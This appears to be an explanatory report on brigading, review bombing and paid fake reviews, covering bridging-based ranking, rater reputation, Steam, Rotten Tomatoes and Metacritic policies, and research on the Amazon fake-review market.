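# Bridging-based ranking and rater reputation as defenses against brigading

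## Why organized groups can distort ratings, and two defenses

Rating systems combine many people's judgments into one score. Online shops average buyers' star ratings, and game stores show the share of players who recommend a title. On the social network X, volunteers' ratings determine whether a correction written by another volunteer appears under a post. This feature, Community Notes, started in 2021 as Birdwatch. Such scores are useful because many people contribute and mostly judge independently. Members of an organized group don't, so they can move a score much further than the same number of unconnected people normally would, since unconnected people seldom all give the same rating.

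This problem can also affect AI developers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Developers then use the predictions as scores to train the first model to give answers people rate highly. Public ratings are useful for this because they are plentiful and come from a wider range of people than a hired panel, but they can also come from a group that wants to change how the model answers.

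### Brigades, fake accounts and honest crowds

In this report, brigading means many accounts rating the same thing together to change its score. IFTAS's *Brigading*, an entry for people who moderate online communities, defines it somewhat more broadly, to include coordinated upvoting and downvoting, floods of good or bad reviews for a business, and mass reporting of an account to get it suspended. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, instead uses the word for coordinated harassment that aims to intimidate and silence people.

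Review bombing is a sudden wave of negative reviews, often over something other than the product's quality, such as a publisher's politics. A brigade may organize the wave, but thousands of customers can also post angry reviews on the same day simply because they all read the same news story.

The easiest way to assemble a brigade is to create Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one person or group controls but that a system counts as separate people. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, in peer-to-peer networks without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. In shops and social networks, the company is the central authority and can check people before admitting them. The Birdwatch pilot, for instance, admitted only users with a verified phone number from a trusted US carrier, two-factor authentication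 and no rule violation in the past year.

Checks of this kind raise the price of each account but don't end the supply. Meta (2026) reported about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stockpiled until they had aged. If sellers are aging accounts in bulk, an old account is only weak evidence of a real person.

Plenty of brigades have no fake members at all. The regulars of a forum may each hold one genuine account and agree to give a film one star. Identity checks are useless against them, because every account passes. Meta (2021) recognized the difference when it introduced a separate rule on brigading, alongside its existing rule against networks built on fake accounts. In practice the two often mix. Social Media Today relayed Meta's account of a network of about 300 accounts in India, some authentic and some duplicates, whose operators also called on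 other people to join in. (Their weapon was abusive comments, but nothing about the method is special to comments.)

Finally, honest people sometimes agree. If a manufacturer ships a faulty batch of kettles, fifty buyers might leave one-star ratings in the same week, which looks a lot like an attack. A system that discarded those ratings would hide the defect from the next buyer.

### What fifty one-star ratings do to a score

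Say 100 buyers have rated a kettle, half with five stars and half with four, for an average of 4.5. Then 50 one-star ratings arrive from a group that never bought it. The stars now add up to 500 across 150 ratings, and the average falls to about 3.3.

The drop equals the attackers' share of all ratings (here a third) times the distance between their rating and the honest average (here 3.5 stars), or about 1.2 stars. Five accounts could do the same damage to a kettle with ten honest ratings, because they would also make up a third of its ratings. Items with few ratings are common. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of four ratings per note in the feature's early data.

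Restoring the average takes far more people than lowering it did. A new five-star rating is only half a star above the old average, while each hostile one-star rating is 3.5 stars below it, so it takes seven new five-star ratings to cancel each hostile one. Canceling all fifty would take 350 five-star ratings, and the kettle had received only 100 ratings in total.

An obvious fix is to replace the average with the median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted. With the 50 hostile ratings included, the median is 4, and it stays there until there are as many attackers as honest buyers. It drops to 2.5 at 100 attackers and to 1 at 101. The group therefore needs a majority to pull the median down to 1, whereas a third of the ratings was enough to seriously distort the average.

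But the median can change abruptly. In this example the honest median was 4.5, halfway between the fours and the fives, and the first one-star rating lowered it to 4 (the next 98 changed nothing). *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) generalizes the median to avoid such jumps and proves that no single contributor can move a score by more than a fixed amount. The limit applies per contributor, though, so someone with a thousand accounts is allowed a thousand times as much influence. The median also distinguishes poorly between products on a five-star scale, where many decent ones would end up at 4 or 5.

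Many sites withhold an item's score until it has a minimum number of ratings. Birdwatch required five before a note could receive a status. A minimum keeps one or two early accounts from deciding the outcome, but does little else. A group with five accounts can meet Birdwatch's requirement on its own, and the kettle had passed any sensible minimum long before the attack.

Requiring a large majority makes it easier for a small group to hide a note. Birdwatch at first showed a note only if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful." Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers noticed coordinated groups could abuse this rule. If a note has ten ratings, all of them helpful, two hostile ratings lower its share to 83 percent, and it disappears.

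All of these rules use only the ratings, so they treat fifty one-star ratings from a brigade the same as fifty from people with broken kettles. A better defense also needs information about the raters.

### Who agrees, and who has been reliable

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree, rather than total approval. Suppose a forum has 60 members in one camp and 40 in another. Everyone in the larger camp likes post A, but nobody in the smaller camp does. Post B gets 30 likes from the larger camp and 25 from the smaller. A has more total likes, 60 to 55, but bridging ranks B higher because A has no support from the smaller camp. If 50 new accounts from the larger camp also like A, its total rises to 110, but B still ranks higher because none of the new likes come from the smaller camp.

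Bridging-based ranking works as long as the attackers share a viewpoint or cannot easily pass for people on both sides. Fifty accounts that always rate alike look like one camp, whether they belong to fifty forum regulars or to one person with a script. The assumption fails if an attacker builds up two sets of accounts with opposite rating histories and has both approve the same item. This fabricated agreement looks like support from opposed raters but comes from one coordinated group. *Gaming Consensus* examines how far attackers could take this against the core of the algorithms that X and Meta use.

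Even when nobody fakes a viewpoint, bridging makes it easier for an organized group to bury an item than to promote it. An item needs approval from both camps, so a group in either camp can block it by rejecting it. If the 50 new accounts in the forum ignored post A and voted against post B instead, B's approval in the larger camp would fall from 50 percent to 27 percent.

Honest agreement among raters on one side also counts for little. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the feature, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that no note appears if raters who disagreed in the past cannot find one they agree on. They doubt that a note without that agreement would have changed many minds anyway. That may be right for a feature meant to inform people across the political spectrum, but it is less reassuring when the note is true and one side refuses to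 accept it.

Rater reputation is a score, based on a rater's past ratings, that determines whether or how much their new ratings count. In the kettle example, if the 50 hostile accounts have no history and each therefore gets a tenth of a normal vote, the average falls to about 4.3 instead of 3.3.

This defense assumes that attackers have no record or a bad one, and that earning a good one takes more effort than the attack is worth. That seems reasonable for newly bought accounts, but it is a poor assumption for forum regulars with years of sensible reviews who join a single campaign. A patient attacker can also rate honestly for a while, build up weight, and then use it all on one target. Large numbers still work too, since 500 accounts with a tenth of a vote each do as much damage as 50 at full weight.

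Rater reputation also requires a standard for deciding which past ratings were right, and often the only one available is what the other raters concluded. A group large enough to decide many outcomes therefore also shapes the standard by which the system judges everyone else, including people who voted against the group. Reputation also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because at first they look the same as new Sybil accounts.

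The two defenses address somewhat different attackers. Reputation works best against new fake accounts. Bridging can also limit the influence of real people with good records, if they all come from one side. Both can mistakenly discount honest people who happen to agree, bridging if they share a viewpoint and reputation if they are new.

### Where the bridging idea came from

The term "bridging-based ranking" comes from *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a policy paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. Ovadya proposed it as an alternative to engagement-based ranking, the common practice of putting whatever will draw the most clicks, comments and viewing time at the top of a feed. Divisive and sensational material attracts attention, so these feeds reward politicians, journalists and entertainers for producing more of it. A bridging-based ranking algorithm instead rewards behavior that bridges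 divides, for example by favoring content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics.

The paper also argued against two popular remedies. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking may improve what they read, but it does little to change what producers have an incentive to make. The underlying concern was that division could pass a threshold beyond which democracy can no longer function. Bridging was meant to reduce that division, and brigades and fake accounts play no part in the case for it.

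In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) turned the proposal into a research program. Their stated goal is to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides," which should create space for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A system is bridging to the extent that it causes such an increase. A feed that merely shows people posts from the other side may not qualify, and some research suggests that this makes relations worse. Nobody can measure trust post by post, so a working system needs a proxy. The most relevant one here is what they call diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with the author.

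They acknowledge that evidence for this stand-in is limited. Puppy videos appeal to every camp without improving political debate, and left and right can also unite around a prejudice against a third group. They expect adversaries to use fake or manipulated accounts against bridging algorithms, but do not know whether these algorithms will be more or less vulnerable than existing ones.

Bridging was in use before it had that name. Ovadya and Thorburn describe YourView, a nonprofit site that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election and combined bridging with reputation. For each policy proposal, it published the unweighted percentage of participants in favor alongside a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most weight to participants with the highest credibility scores. Participants earned credibility mainly when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on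 the issue. The idea extended to a circular rule under which people are credible if credible opponents trust them. Google's PageRank is circular in the same way, since a web page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

Bridging-based ranking became associated with resistance to manipulation through Birdwatch, whose engineers developed their algorithm at about the same time as Ovadya coined the term. They had decided to publish both their code and their ratings data, so any attacker could study exactly how the scoring worked. Baxter and colleagues recall that this meant they could not simply add up the votes. They spent a long time on variants of PageRank before choosing a bridging algorithm, which did best in their tests and which they describe as naturally resistant to manipulation. Those tests included some simulated attacks but relied mostly on real ratings from the pilot, which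 for a long time had between 1,000 and 10,000 contributors.

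## Review bombing of games and films

Game stores and film sites were dealing with organized raters years before Birdwatch existed. Their main defenses were to check whether people had bought the product, make them wait before rating it, or leave whole days of reviews out of the score, rather than to use bridging or rater reputation. Most of these rules came soon after a large wave of bad reviews, so they can be checked against a real attack.

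### Steam's purchase rule and its charts

Steam, Valve's store for PC games, calculates a game's score as the percentage of its reviews that are positive. Since September 2016, the score has excluded reviews from people who activated the game with a product key instead of buying it on Steam. Valve introduced the rule to stop developers from inflating their scores, not to stop review bombing. Developers can give out keys for free, and some used them to post praise from alternate accounts or paid others to write it. Valve (2016) found at least 160 titles with a substantially higher percentage of positive reviews among key users than among direct buyers, though some of these games had devoted fans outside Steam.

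Requiring reviewers to buy the game makes bombing expensive for outsiders. For 2,000 people who don't own a $20 game, lowering its score would require spending $40,000 in total, much of which goes to the developer they are trying to hurt. People who already own the game pay nothing extra, and they are often the angry ones.

By September 2017, review bombing was a familiar problem on Steam. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam now fighting review bombs with diagrams* lists Firewatch and Grand Theft Auto V among the targets of a single month. On September 19, Wawro (2017) reported in *Steam considers preventing review bombs, adds graphs instead* that Valve had considered changing how players review games but decided against it. Instead, it added a chart of positive and negative reviews over time to each game's page. When Steam detected an unusual spike of negative reviews, it showed a warning above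 the reviews and let shoppers read only those from the spike, but all the reviews still counted toward the score. The warning for Firewatch, which GamesBeat quoted, covered September 11 to 16.

Valve had found that a review-bombed game's score usually returns to its earlier level once the controversy is over. PC Gamer found this somewhat reassuring, but worried that campaigners would share Steam's new review histogram as proof of their success. Developer Megan Fox, quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts*, objected that older games no longer sell enough copies for their scores to recover.

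The arithmetic is on Fox's side. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, 90 percent of them positive, and 2,000 negative ones arrive in a week. The score falls to 75 percent. If later reviews are again 90 percent positive, it takes 24,000 of them just to get back to 85 percent. A current hit might manage that, but a game with 100 new reviews a month would need 20 years. (Steam also displays a separate score for the past 30 days, which recovers much faster.)

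### Leaving out the off-topic days

Valve went further on March 15, 2019, announcing that it would exclude off-topic review bombs from Steam scores (Game Developer, *Steam user reviews will no longer count 'off-topic review bombs'*, 2019). According to the announcement, reprinted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, a tool scans all games for anomalous review activity in close to real time but does not identify the cause. Valve staff then investigate. If they conclude that the wave is off-topic, they mark when it began and ended, notify the developer, and exclude all reviews from that period from the score. The reviews remain readable, and users can change a setting to include them in the scores they see.

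Valve treats a wave of reviews as off-topic if it considers the focus unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. GamesBeat's *Valve plans to mitigate ‘off-topic review bombs’ on Steam* gives the example of Devotion, a Taiwanese horror game that players had recently review-bombed over an image insulting China's president. This seems like an easy case, since the insult has little to do with the game's quality.

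Because the exclusion works by date and Valve said it could not feasibly read every review, a careful review from someone uninvolved in the review bombing does not count toward the score if it is posted during an excluded period. This is inconsistent with how Valve treats single reviews. According to Valve's *User Reviews*, its current guide for developers, a review that moderators flag as off-topic becomes less visible but still counts. The same review posted during an excluded wave does not count, so in practice a complaint loses its weight because many people made it at once.

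The tool can only find waves of reviews that stand out, so a group that spread its reviews over several months might never trigger it. A spike is also not good evidence of abuse. When Valve ran the tool over Steam's entire history, Valve found many reasons for unusual activity, and off-topic review bombs were only a small number of the cases.

Protests over the terms of sale were harder to classify. Valve reported long internal debates about digital rights management (DRM, software that restricts copying) and changes to the license agreement players must accept. It decided to treat waves about either as off-topic, reasoning that the general player cares less about them. In its current guide, Valve is more accepting of such complaints, at least in individual reviews, and describes a developer's business practices as a valid subject for feedback. But it also tells developers that it will remove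 a wave from the score if the cause is unrelated to the product or service. These two statements leave it unclear how Valve would treat a large protest about business practices.

### The Helldivers 2 protest

In May 2024, Sony, the publisher of the online shooter Helldivers 2, announced that people who played through Steam would have to link a PlayStation Network account. Many had been playing without one, and some lived in countries where Sony didn't offer these accounts, so they risked losing a game they had paid for. Owners protested by posting a mass of negative reviews, and Sony dropped the requirement within days.

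This was brigading, but it also gave consumers useful information. Anyone in an unsupported country who bought the game that week might soon have been unable to play it, and the score should arguably have reflected that. Requiring proof of purchase could not have stopped the protest, because the protesters were customers with hours of playing time. Anomaly detection would have easily found the wave of reviews but could not have determined whether the complaint was fair.

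Valve's 2019 policy is also unclear on whether the account requirement was off-topic. Under its general test, the requirement was on-topic because it affected whether future buyers would be happy. But it also closely resembled a change to the license agreement, which Valve had decided to treat as off-topic. Valve's staff make the decision, and the company both earns money from publishers' sales and needs buyers to trust its reviews. Players who disagree with a ruling can turn off the exclusion for themselves, but everyone else still sees a score that leaves out the excluded reviews.

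It isn't clear how much the score itself contributes to a protest's success. Valve reports no correlation between review bombs and purchasing, but gives no data. It also says a game's score affects its algorithmic visibility in the store only if it falls below 40 percent positive. If Valve is right, the publicity from a review bomb may hurt a publisher more than the lower score does.

Some developers complain instead that Valve does too little. Notebookcheck describes a small developer whose game received a string of negative reviews accusing him of celebrating a political influencer's death. Valve's support staff let the reviews stay up, even though they didn't discuss the gameplay or graphics.

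In August 2025 Valve made another change, which doesn't require anyone to judge reviewers' motives. Steam now shows separate review scores for different languages by default (GamingOnLinux, *Valve announce language-specific user review scores for Steam games*, 2025), though users can switch them off.

Separate scores for each language should help when a grievance is local. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2024) describes how this kind of grievance affected Overwatch 2. Two thirds of the game's reviews were in Chinese, and 97 percent of those were negative, because players in China had lost access to their accounts when the developer, Blizzard, and its Chinese partner ended their agreement. If 70 percent of the remaining reviews were positive, a combined score would be about 25 percent. Separate scores of 3 percent for Chinese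 and 70 percent for the rest would give each group of readers a fairer idea of what to expect. But language scores can't separate protesters from other customers who write in the same language.

### Tickets and waiting periods

Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews of films and television, had a more basic problem in early 2019 because people could express a view on a film before anyone had seen it. Its "Want to See" percentage measured interest in upcoming films. After a campaign lasting weeks, the figure for Captain Marvel was 29 percent, according to *Rotten Tomatoes Removes ‘Captain Marvel’ Anticipation Score in Response to Trolls* (2019).

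Rotten Tomatoes stopped showing the percentage on February 25 and disabled comments on unreleased films. The site's *Hello, we're making some changes* mentions bad actors and comments bordering on trolling, but says the percentage was dropped because visitors confused it with the Audience Score, the share of users who liked a film after its release.

Barring ratings before release wasn't enough to protect *Captain Marvel* on Rotten Tomatoes, since hostile raters only had to wait for opening night. On March 8, the day after the film's first evening showings, Fortune (2019) reported more than 10,000 user ratings and a score of 34 percent, compared with 81 percent from critics. The displayed total had been above 58,000 that morning. CinemaBlend's *Why Thousands Of Captain Marvel Reviews Were Purged From Rotten Tomatoes* explains that a bug had included pre-release votes in the count. After the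 count was corrected to about 7,000, the score was still only 35 percent.

On May 23, the Associated Press (2019) reported the next step, a badge for users who had bought a ticket. The site marks a rating as verified if the email address on the user's account matches the one used to buy a ticket from Fandango, the ticket seller that owns Rotten Tomatoes. Rotten Tomatoes made the score from verified ratings the first one visitors see, with the score from all users a click away (*We’re introducing Verified Ratings and Reviews*). Only one person per purchase can be verified, so a group can't get ten verified ratings by buying ten tickets in one order.

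Attackers therefore have to buy a ticket to affect the main score, but this requirement also excludes many honest viewers. According to the Rotten Tomatoes help page, these include people who bought a paper ticket, went with a friend who paid, or live outside the United States. CGMagazine's *Rotten Tomatoes Drops Audience Score For Popcornmeter* also notes that the arrangement appears to favor Fandango. Ticket buyers are also a biased sample, since they often paid for the film because they expected to like it.

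The larger gap is in television and streaming, where Rotten Tomatoes has no tickets to check and shows a score from all users. Gizmodo noted that people campaigning against the Star Wars series The Acolyte were apparently so careless that they also bombed Acolytes, an unrelated horror film from 2008. For titles that need extra attention, a measure called Community Watch requires unverified users to write a review instead of leaving only a star rating. This adds little delay because a review can be as short as eight characters.

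Metacritic, which publishes critics' and users' scores for games, films and music, instead delayed user ratings of new games. Sony released The Last of Us Part II on June 19, 2020. The game's user score fell below 4 out of 10 at its lowest, according to Gamepressure's *Metacritic Claims The Last of Us 2 Didn't Change Website's Review System*. More than 130,000 people eventually rated it, while most major games had fewer than 10,000 ratings. In July users noticed that they could no longer rate new games immediately. GameSpot's *Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games* quotes the company as saying that a 36-hour wait would ensure people had time to play first. Metacritic denied that it made the change because of The Last of Us Part II.

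The 36-hour delay blocks reviews posted minutes after release, but it doesn't verify that reviewers own the game or played it during that time. It would also have done little against the wave of June 2020. In *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021) found that the very negative reviews were concentrated in the first four to six days, and the delay would have left most of that period open to reviews.

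### How bombs differ from ordinary reviews

Cantone and colleagues collected 65,466 written reviews of The Last of Us Part II and analyzed the 51,120 in English. About 70 percent gave a score of 0, 1 or 10. The reviews came in two waves, and people in both were partly trying to move the game's overall score. The negative wave came first, from people angry about the game's female leads and same-sex romance, among other things. A positive wave followed, and some of its members admitted that the game didn't deserve a 10 and that they were only trying to cancel out the zeros.

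Fake accounts seem to have played a small part. Based on clues such as near-identical usernames and copied text, 1,722 reviews looked suspicious, less than 4 percent of the total. This is probably an undercount, because good fakes are hard to detect and Metacritic may already have deleted some. But 79 percent of the reviewers had never reviewed anything else on the site, and the share was about the same in both factions.

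A rater reputation system would have made the score worse in this case by giving these newcomers less weight. The newcomers gave an average of 5.15, while people who had written other reviews gave 4.63, because many of the newcomers had come to defend the game. Counting only the experienced reviewers would have lowered the English average from about 5.0 to 4.6.

Coronado-Blázquez looked for broader patterns in Metacritic's PC games, treating a game as probably bombed if critics rated it at least 4 points higher than users did on a ten-point scale. Only 68 games qualified, with an average of 777 user reviews each, compared with 80 for other games. Some of that difference must come from popularity, since bombing mostly affects big releases. A classifier trained on the wording of reviews was right 88 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged only 4 percent of ordinary reviews, but missed 27 percent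 of those labeled as bombing.

Those labels are somewhat suspect because they depend on the critics being right. A game that worked for critics but broke for everyone else could look like a victim of review bombing. The words most typical of the supposed bombs included "refund," "money," "promise" and the names of large studios, but no political or LGBTQ terms. Many of these reviewers were complaining about prices, disappointing remakes and broken promises, which are fairly ordinary reasons not to buy a game. A filter trained on such labels could easily remove legitimate protest.

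Cantone and colleagues propose two alternatives to removing reviews, but did not test either. One is to let people rate a game before release and again afterward. Rotten Tomatoes did nearly the opposite, but they argue that a rush of new accounts before release would be easier to recognize as suspicious than one on launch day. The other is to have experienced users judge reviews assigned by the site, so they can't choose their targets.

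### Would bridging have helped?

Bridging would be hard to apply to The Last of Us Part II, even though its reviewers formed two hostile camps. The algorithm needs past ratings to work out who usually disagrees with whom, and four in five of the English reviewers had none on Metacritic. Even a long history might not help much, because the sides change from one dispute to the next. Someone's ratings of other games mostly reflect whether they like shooters or puzzles, which is a poor guide to their views on same-sex romance and an even poorer one to their views on DRM.

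Helldivers 2 is a more basic problem for bridging, because its owners weren't divided into two stable sides. Players who disagreed about most other things could agree that they didn't want to lose access to the game. A bridging algorithm would probably have counted that agreement as unusually strong evidence against the game and lowered its score. That would be reasonable if the score is meant to warn buyers, but the publisher would see it as no defense against review bombing.

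Bridging can also work poorly when reviewers split neatly into two groups. In the Overwatch 2 example, a score that required approval from both Chinese reviewers and everyone else would be very low, even though most of the second group liked the game. Separate scores are more useful there because the two groups received different products.

Bridging might work better for choosing which reviews to display. Valve acknowledged in 2016 that on some games a small group could skew what shoppers saw by consistently marking particular reviews as helpful. People who do this regularly leave the long voting record that a bridging algorithm needs. A review that both fans and critics of a game find helpful is also probably worth reading.

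## The market for fake reviews on Amazon

Steam's purchase rule makes it expensive for outsiders to attack a game. Amazon also marks reviews from people who bought the product there, but this does little to stop sellers from inflating their own scores, because a seller can refund customers after they buy and praise the product.

### How a seller buys a five-star review

Research assistants for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) joined the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review." Between March and October 2020, about 23 groups were active on a typical day. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. Many people belonged to several groups, so adding these numbers up across groups would overstate the size of the market. Facebook sometimes deleted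 groups, but they quickly came back.

A seller posts a photo of a product with a phrase such as "need reviews." Interested members send a private message, and the seller replies with search keywords instead of a link, to avoid Amazon's detection software. The member finds the product on Amazon, pays the full price, typically waits ten days at the seller's request, and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal, usually along with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15 percent of products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15.

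Because the recruit bought the product, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase," although the recruit often never opened the box. Amazon has at times let sellers give away products for review, but reviewers in those programs normally disclose the gift and can give any rating.

These recruits are mostly ordinary shoppers. Oak and Shafiq (2021) interviewed some of them for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* and found that 75 percent had first heard of the trade through targeted Facebook advertisements. The interviewees belonged to six groups on average, and the recruiting agents often acted as go-betweens for the sellers. Such a campaign is paid brigading, but it needs no Sybil accounts, so identity checks would not stop it.

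### What one review costs

A seller who refunds a recruit the whole price gets most of that money back from Amazon as the proceeds of the sale. In an example from He and colleagues, a $25 product costs $15 to make. The seller sends the recruit $27.37 to cover the price, 6.56 percent sales tax and PayPal's 2.9 percent fee. Amazon keeps an 8 percent commission and pays the seller $23. The seller loses $4.37 on the payments and $15 on the product, so the review costs about $19.

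An ordinary sale of the same product earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 extra sales. In general, when the seller pays no extra commission to the recruit,

break-even sales = (1 − m + t + f + c) / (m − c)

where m is the seller's profit margin before fees as a share of the price, t is the sales tax rate, f is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's commission. The price itself drops out. If the product costs $20 to make instead of $15, the margin falls from 40 to 20 percent, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. When two products sell at the same price, buying reviews is therefore more attractive for the one that is cheaper to make, which is often the worse one.

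The same arithmetic helps explain why the researchers saw sellers buying only positive reviews. A one-star review of a rival's $25 product would cost a seller about $27, none of which the seller would get back from Amazon, and any customers it scared away might go to one of a dozen other sellers.

The typical product in the study had 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 when its seller started recruiting reviewers. Raising a simple average from 4.4 to 4.6 takes 23 five-star reviews, which would cost about $450 for the product that costs $15 to make. Manipulation is profitable when the gain is larger than the number of accounts needed times the price per account. If a defense doubled the price per account to $39, the same campaign would cost about $890, and a seller who expected to gain $600 from it would not run it.

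### What the campaigns achieved

Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon when the recruiting began, and only 14 percent had a rating below four stars. Almost none came from well-known brands.

After recruiting began, the average rating of a week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then started to fall back after two weeks. The number of reviews per week nearly doubled and stayed high for more than a month. The products moved up in Amazon's search results. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, but the increase includes the recruits' own purchases, and many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

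To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Seventy-four products had started recruiting reviewers around then and got almost no lasting increase in reviews. The researchers compared them with products from the other 1,307, matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews because the 74 were older and had more reviews. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The rank number of the 74 products rose by about 22 percent, meaning that they sold worse, while that of the comparison products fell by about 16 percent.

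This is fairly good evidence that the reviews themselves increased sales. Recruits bought the product in both groups, so those purchases shouldn't explain much of the difference. The difference also disappeared when the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later. But they measured sales rank, not profit, so it is unclear how many campaigns earned back their cost.

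Sales fell after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. Two months after recruiting ended, more than a fifth of new ratings were one star among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when it began.

These results suggest that most products in this market don't fit some economists' argument that fake reviews might work like advertising, giving good new products a first push. The one-star reviews posted after a campaign were also more likely to contain words such as "broke," "return" and "waste money." The buyers who wrote them had expected something better, but some may have been trying to lower an inflated score, so their ratings could exaggerate how bad the products were.

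### Amazon's late deletions

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of products whose sellers were seen recruiting reviewers, compared with 23 percent for competing products. It seems to have chosen reasonably well, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer text than those it kept, as one would expect if sellers were asking for these features. The verified-purchase label didn't help identify fake reviews, since 98 percent of the deleted reviews had it, compared with 96 percent of the rest.

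Amazon deleted reviews too slowly to stop most sellers from getting extra sales. Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days, and the average was over 100, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

Amazon also didn't lower the products' improved search positions, which were still mostly intact two months after the campaigns ended. He et al. suggest lowering a product's position when Amazon deletes its fake reviews. This would reduce the gain from a campaign, which can be as effective as making each review more expensive.

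### Finding the buyers through shared reviewers

Sellers can easily change the wording or timing of fake reviews, but finding new people to write them is harder. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) used this difficulty to identify products whose sellers buy fake reviews, instead of identifying individual fake reviews.

They built a network in which two products are connected if the same accounts reviewed both. Products often share reviewers when their sellers recruit from the same Facebook groups. An ordinary humidifier and phone case rarely do, because each draws its reviewers from millions of customers. The two most useful measures were the clustering coefficient, which is high if the products connected to a product are also connected to each other, and eigenvector centrality, which is high if a product shares reviewers with other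 well-connected products.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the products, treating those from the Facebook groups as known cases of bought reviews, and tested it on the rest. It was right 82 percent of the time using only network measures, 81 percent using ratings, dates and similar data, 77 percent using review text, and 60 percent using images. Combining all of these raised accuracy to 86 percent. Network measures were only one percentage point more accurate than ratings, dates and similar data, so the better argument for them is that sellers would find them more expensive to evade.

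They also tested the idea on Amazon's whole home and kitchen category, with about 65,000 products and 6.1 million reviewers. Software sorted the products into 20 clusters without being told which ones bought reviews. Two of the clusters together held 3.4 percent of the products but about 70 percent of those the classifier flagged. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier relies heavily on the same network measures that helped form the clusters.

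False alarms are a bigger problem. In the test, the network version flagged about 16 percent of the products whose sellers the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers (a few of these sellers may have been buying reviews elsewhere). Sellers were known to have bought reviews for more than a third of the products in the sample, but the share in a whole category could be much lower. If sellers buy reviews for 200 out of 10,000 products, the classifier would catch about 160 of them and also flag nearly 1,600 others. Its flags would be useful for deciding which products to investigate, but far too unreliable for automatic bans. Bans would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors, as He and colleagues point out.

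The trade apparently continued after the deletions of 2020. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) estimates from public data alone that about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews belonged to groups with strong signs of coordinated recruiting. That figure counts all the reviews in suspicious groups, so it may include some honest ones. The paper's method found 92.2 percent of the recruited reviewers whom the researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that also appeared in Facebook recruiting groups.

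### Hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia

Hotel reviews can show what happens when posting costs almost nothing. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared the reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night there through its site in the previous six months.

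For the average hotel, one- and two-star reviews made up 25 percent of reviews on TripAdvisor and 15 percent on Expedia. This difference alone is weak evidence of cheating, because the sites may attract different travelers. The researchers therefore looked at whether the gap was larger for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbors did.

The researchers expected small owners to cheat more, because a company with 41 hotels that gets caught faking reviews for one of them also puts the other 40 at risk. TripAdvisor had punished an entire Irish hotel group after an executive at one of its hotels solicited positive reviews.

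The results fit this theory. At 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the average for a hotel, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews than expected for a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel within half a kilometer of such an independent competitor had about six more one- and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel.

TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which could account for the extra five-star reviews. It is much harder to see why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. The method also measures only differences between types of hotels, so it would miss fake reviews if every hotel on TripAdvisor had ten of them.

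Fake negative reviews make more sense for hotels than for sellers on Amazon, because a hotel often competes directly with the one across the street and has a good chance of winning any guest its rival loses. Fake hotel reviews were also cheap. Mayzlin and colleagues mention people on Fiverr, a website for small jobs, who offered to write positive or negative ones for $5.

Requiring a booking or a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive, especially for people attacking someone else's business. Sellers who review their own products get most of the money back, so the requirement works better against review bombing by outsiders than against the trade in fake reviews on Amazon.

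### Reviews written by AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned in commentary quoted by the law firm ZwillGen that AI tools can quickly and cheaply produce large numbers of realistic fake reviews. The UK's regulator now advises shoppers to be suspicious of reviews that seem too polished. Neither warning shows how common AI-written fake reviews are. A polished style is also a poor test for them, since honest customers use AI to write too.

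How much AI lowers the price of a fake review probably depends on the site. The $19 in the Amazon example covers the product, taxes and fees, with nothing for writing, so free text would hardly make a verified review cheaper. On a site where anyone can post, writing was a large part of what the $5 bought, and AI could reduce the price to little more than the cost of an account.

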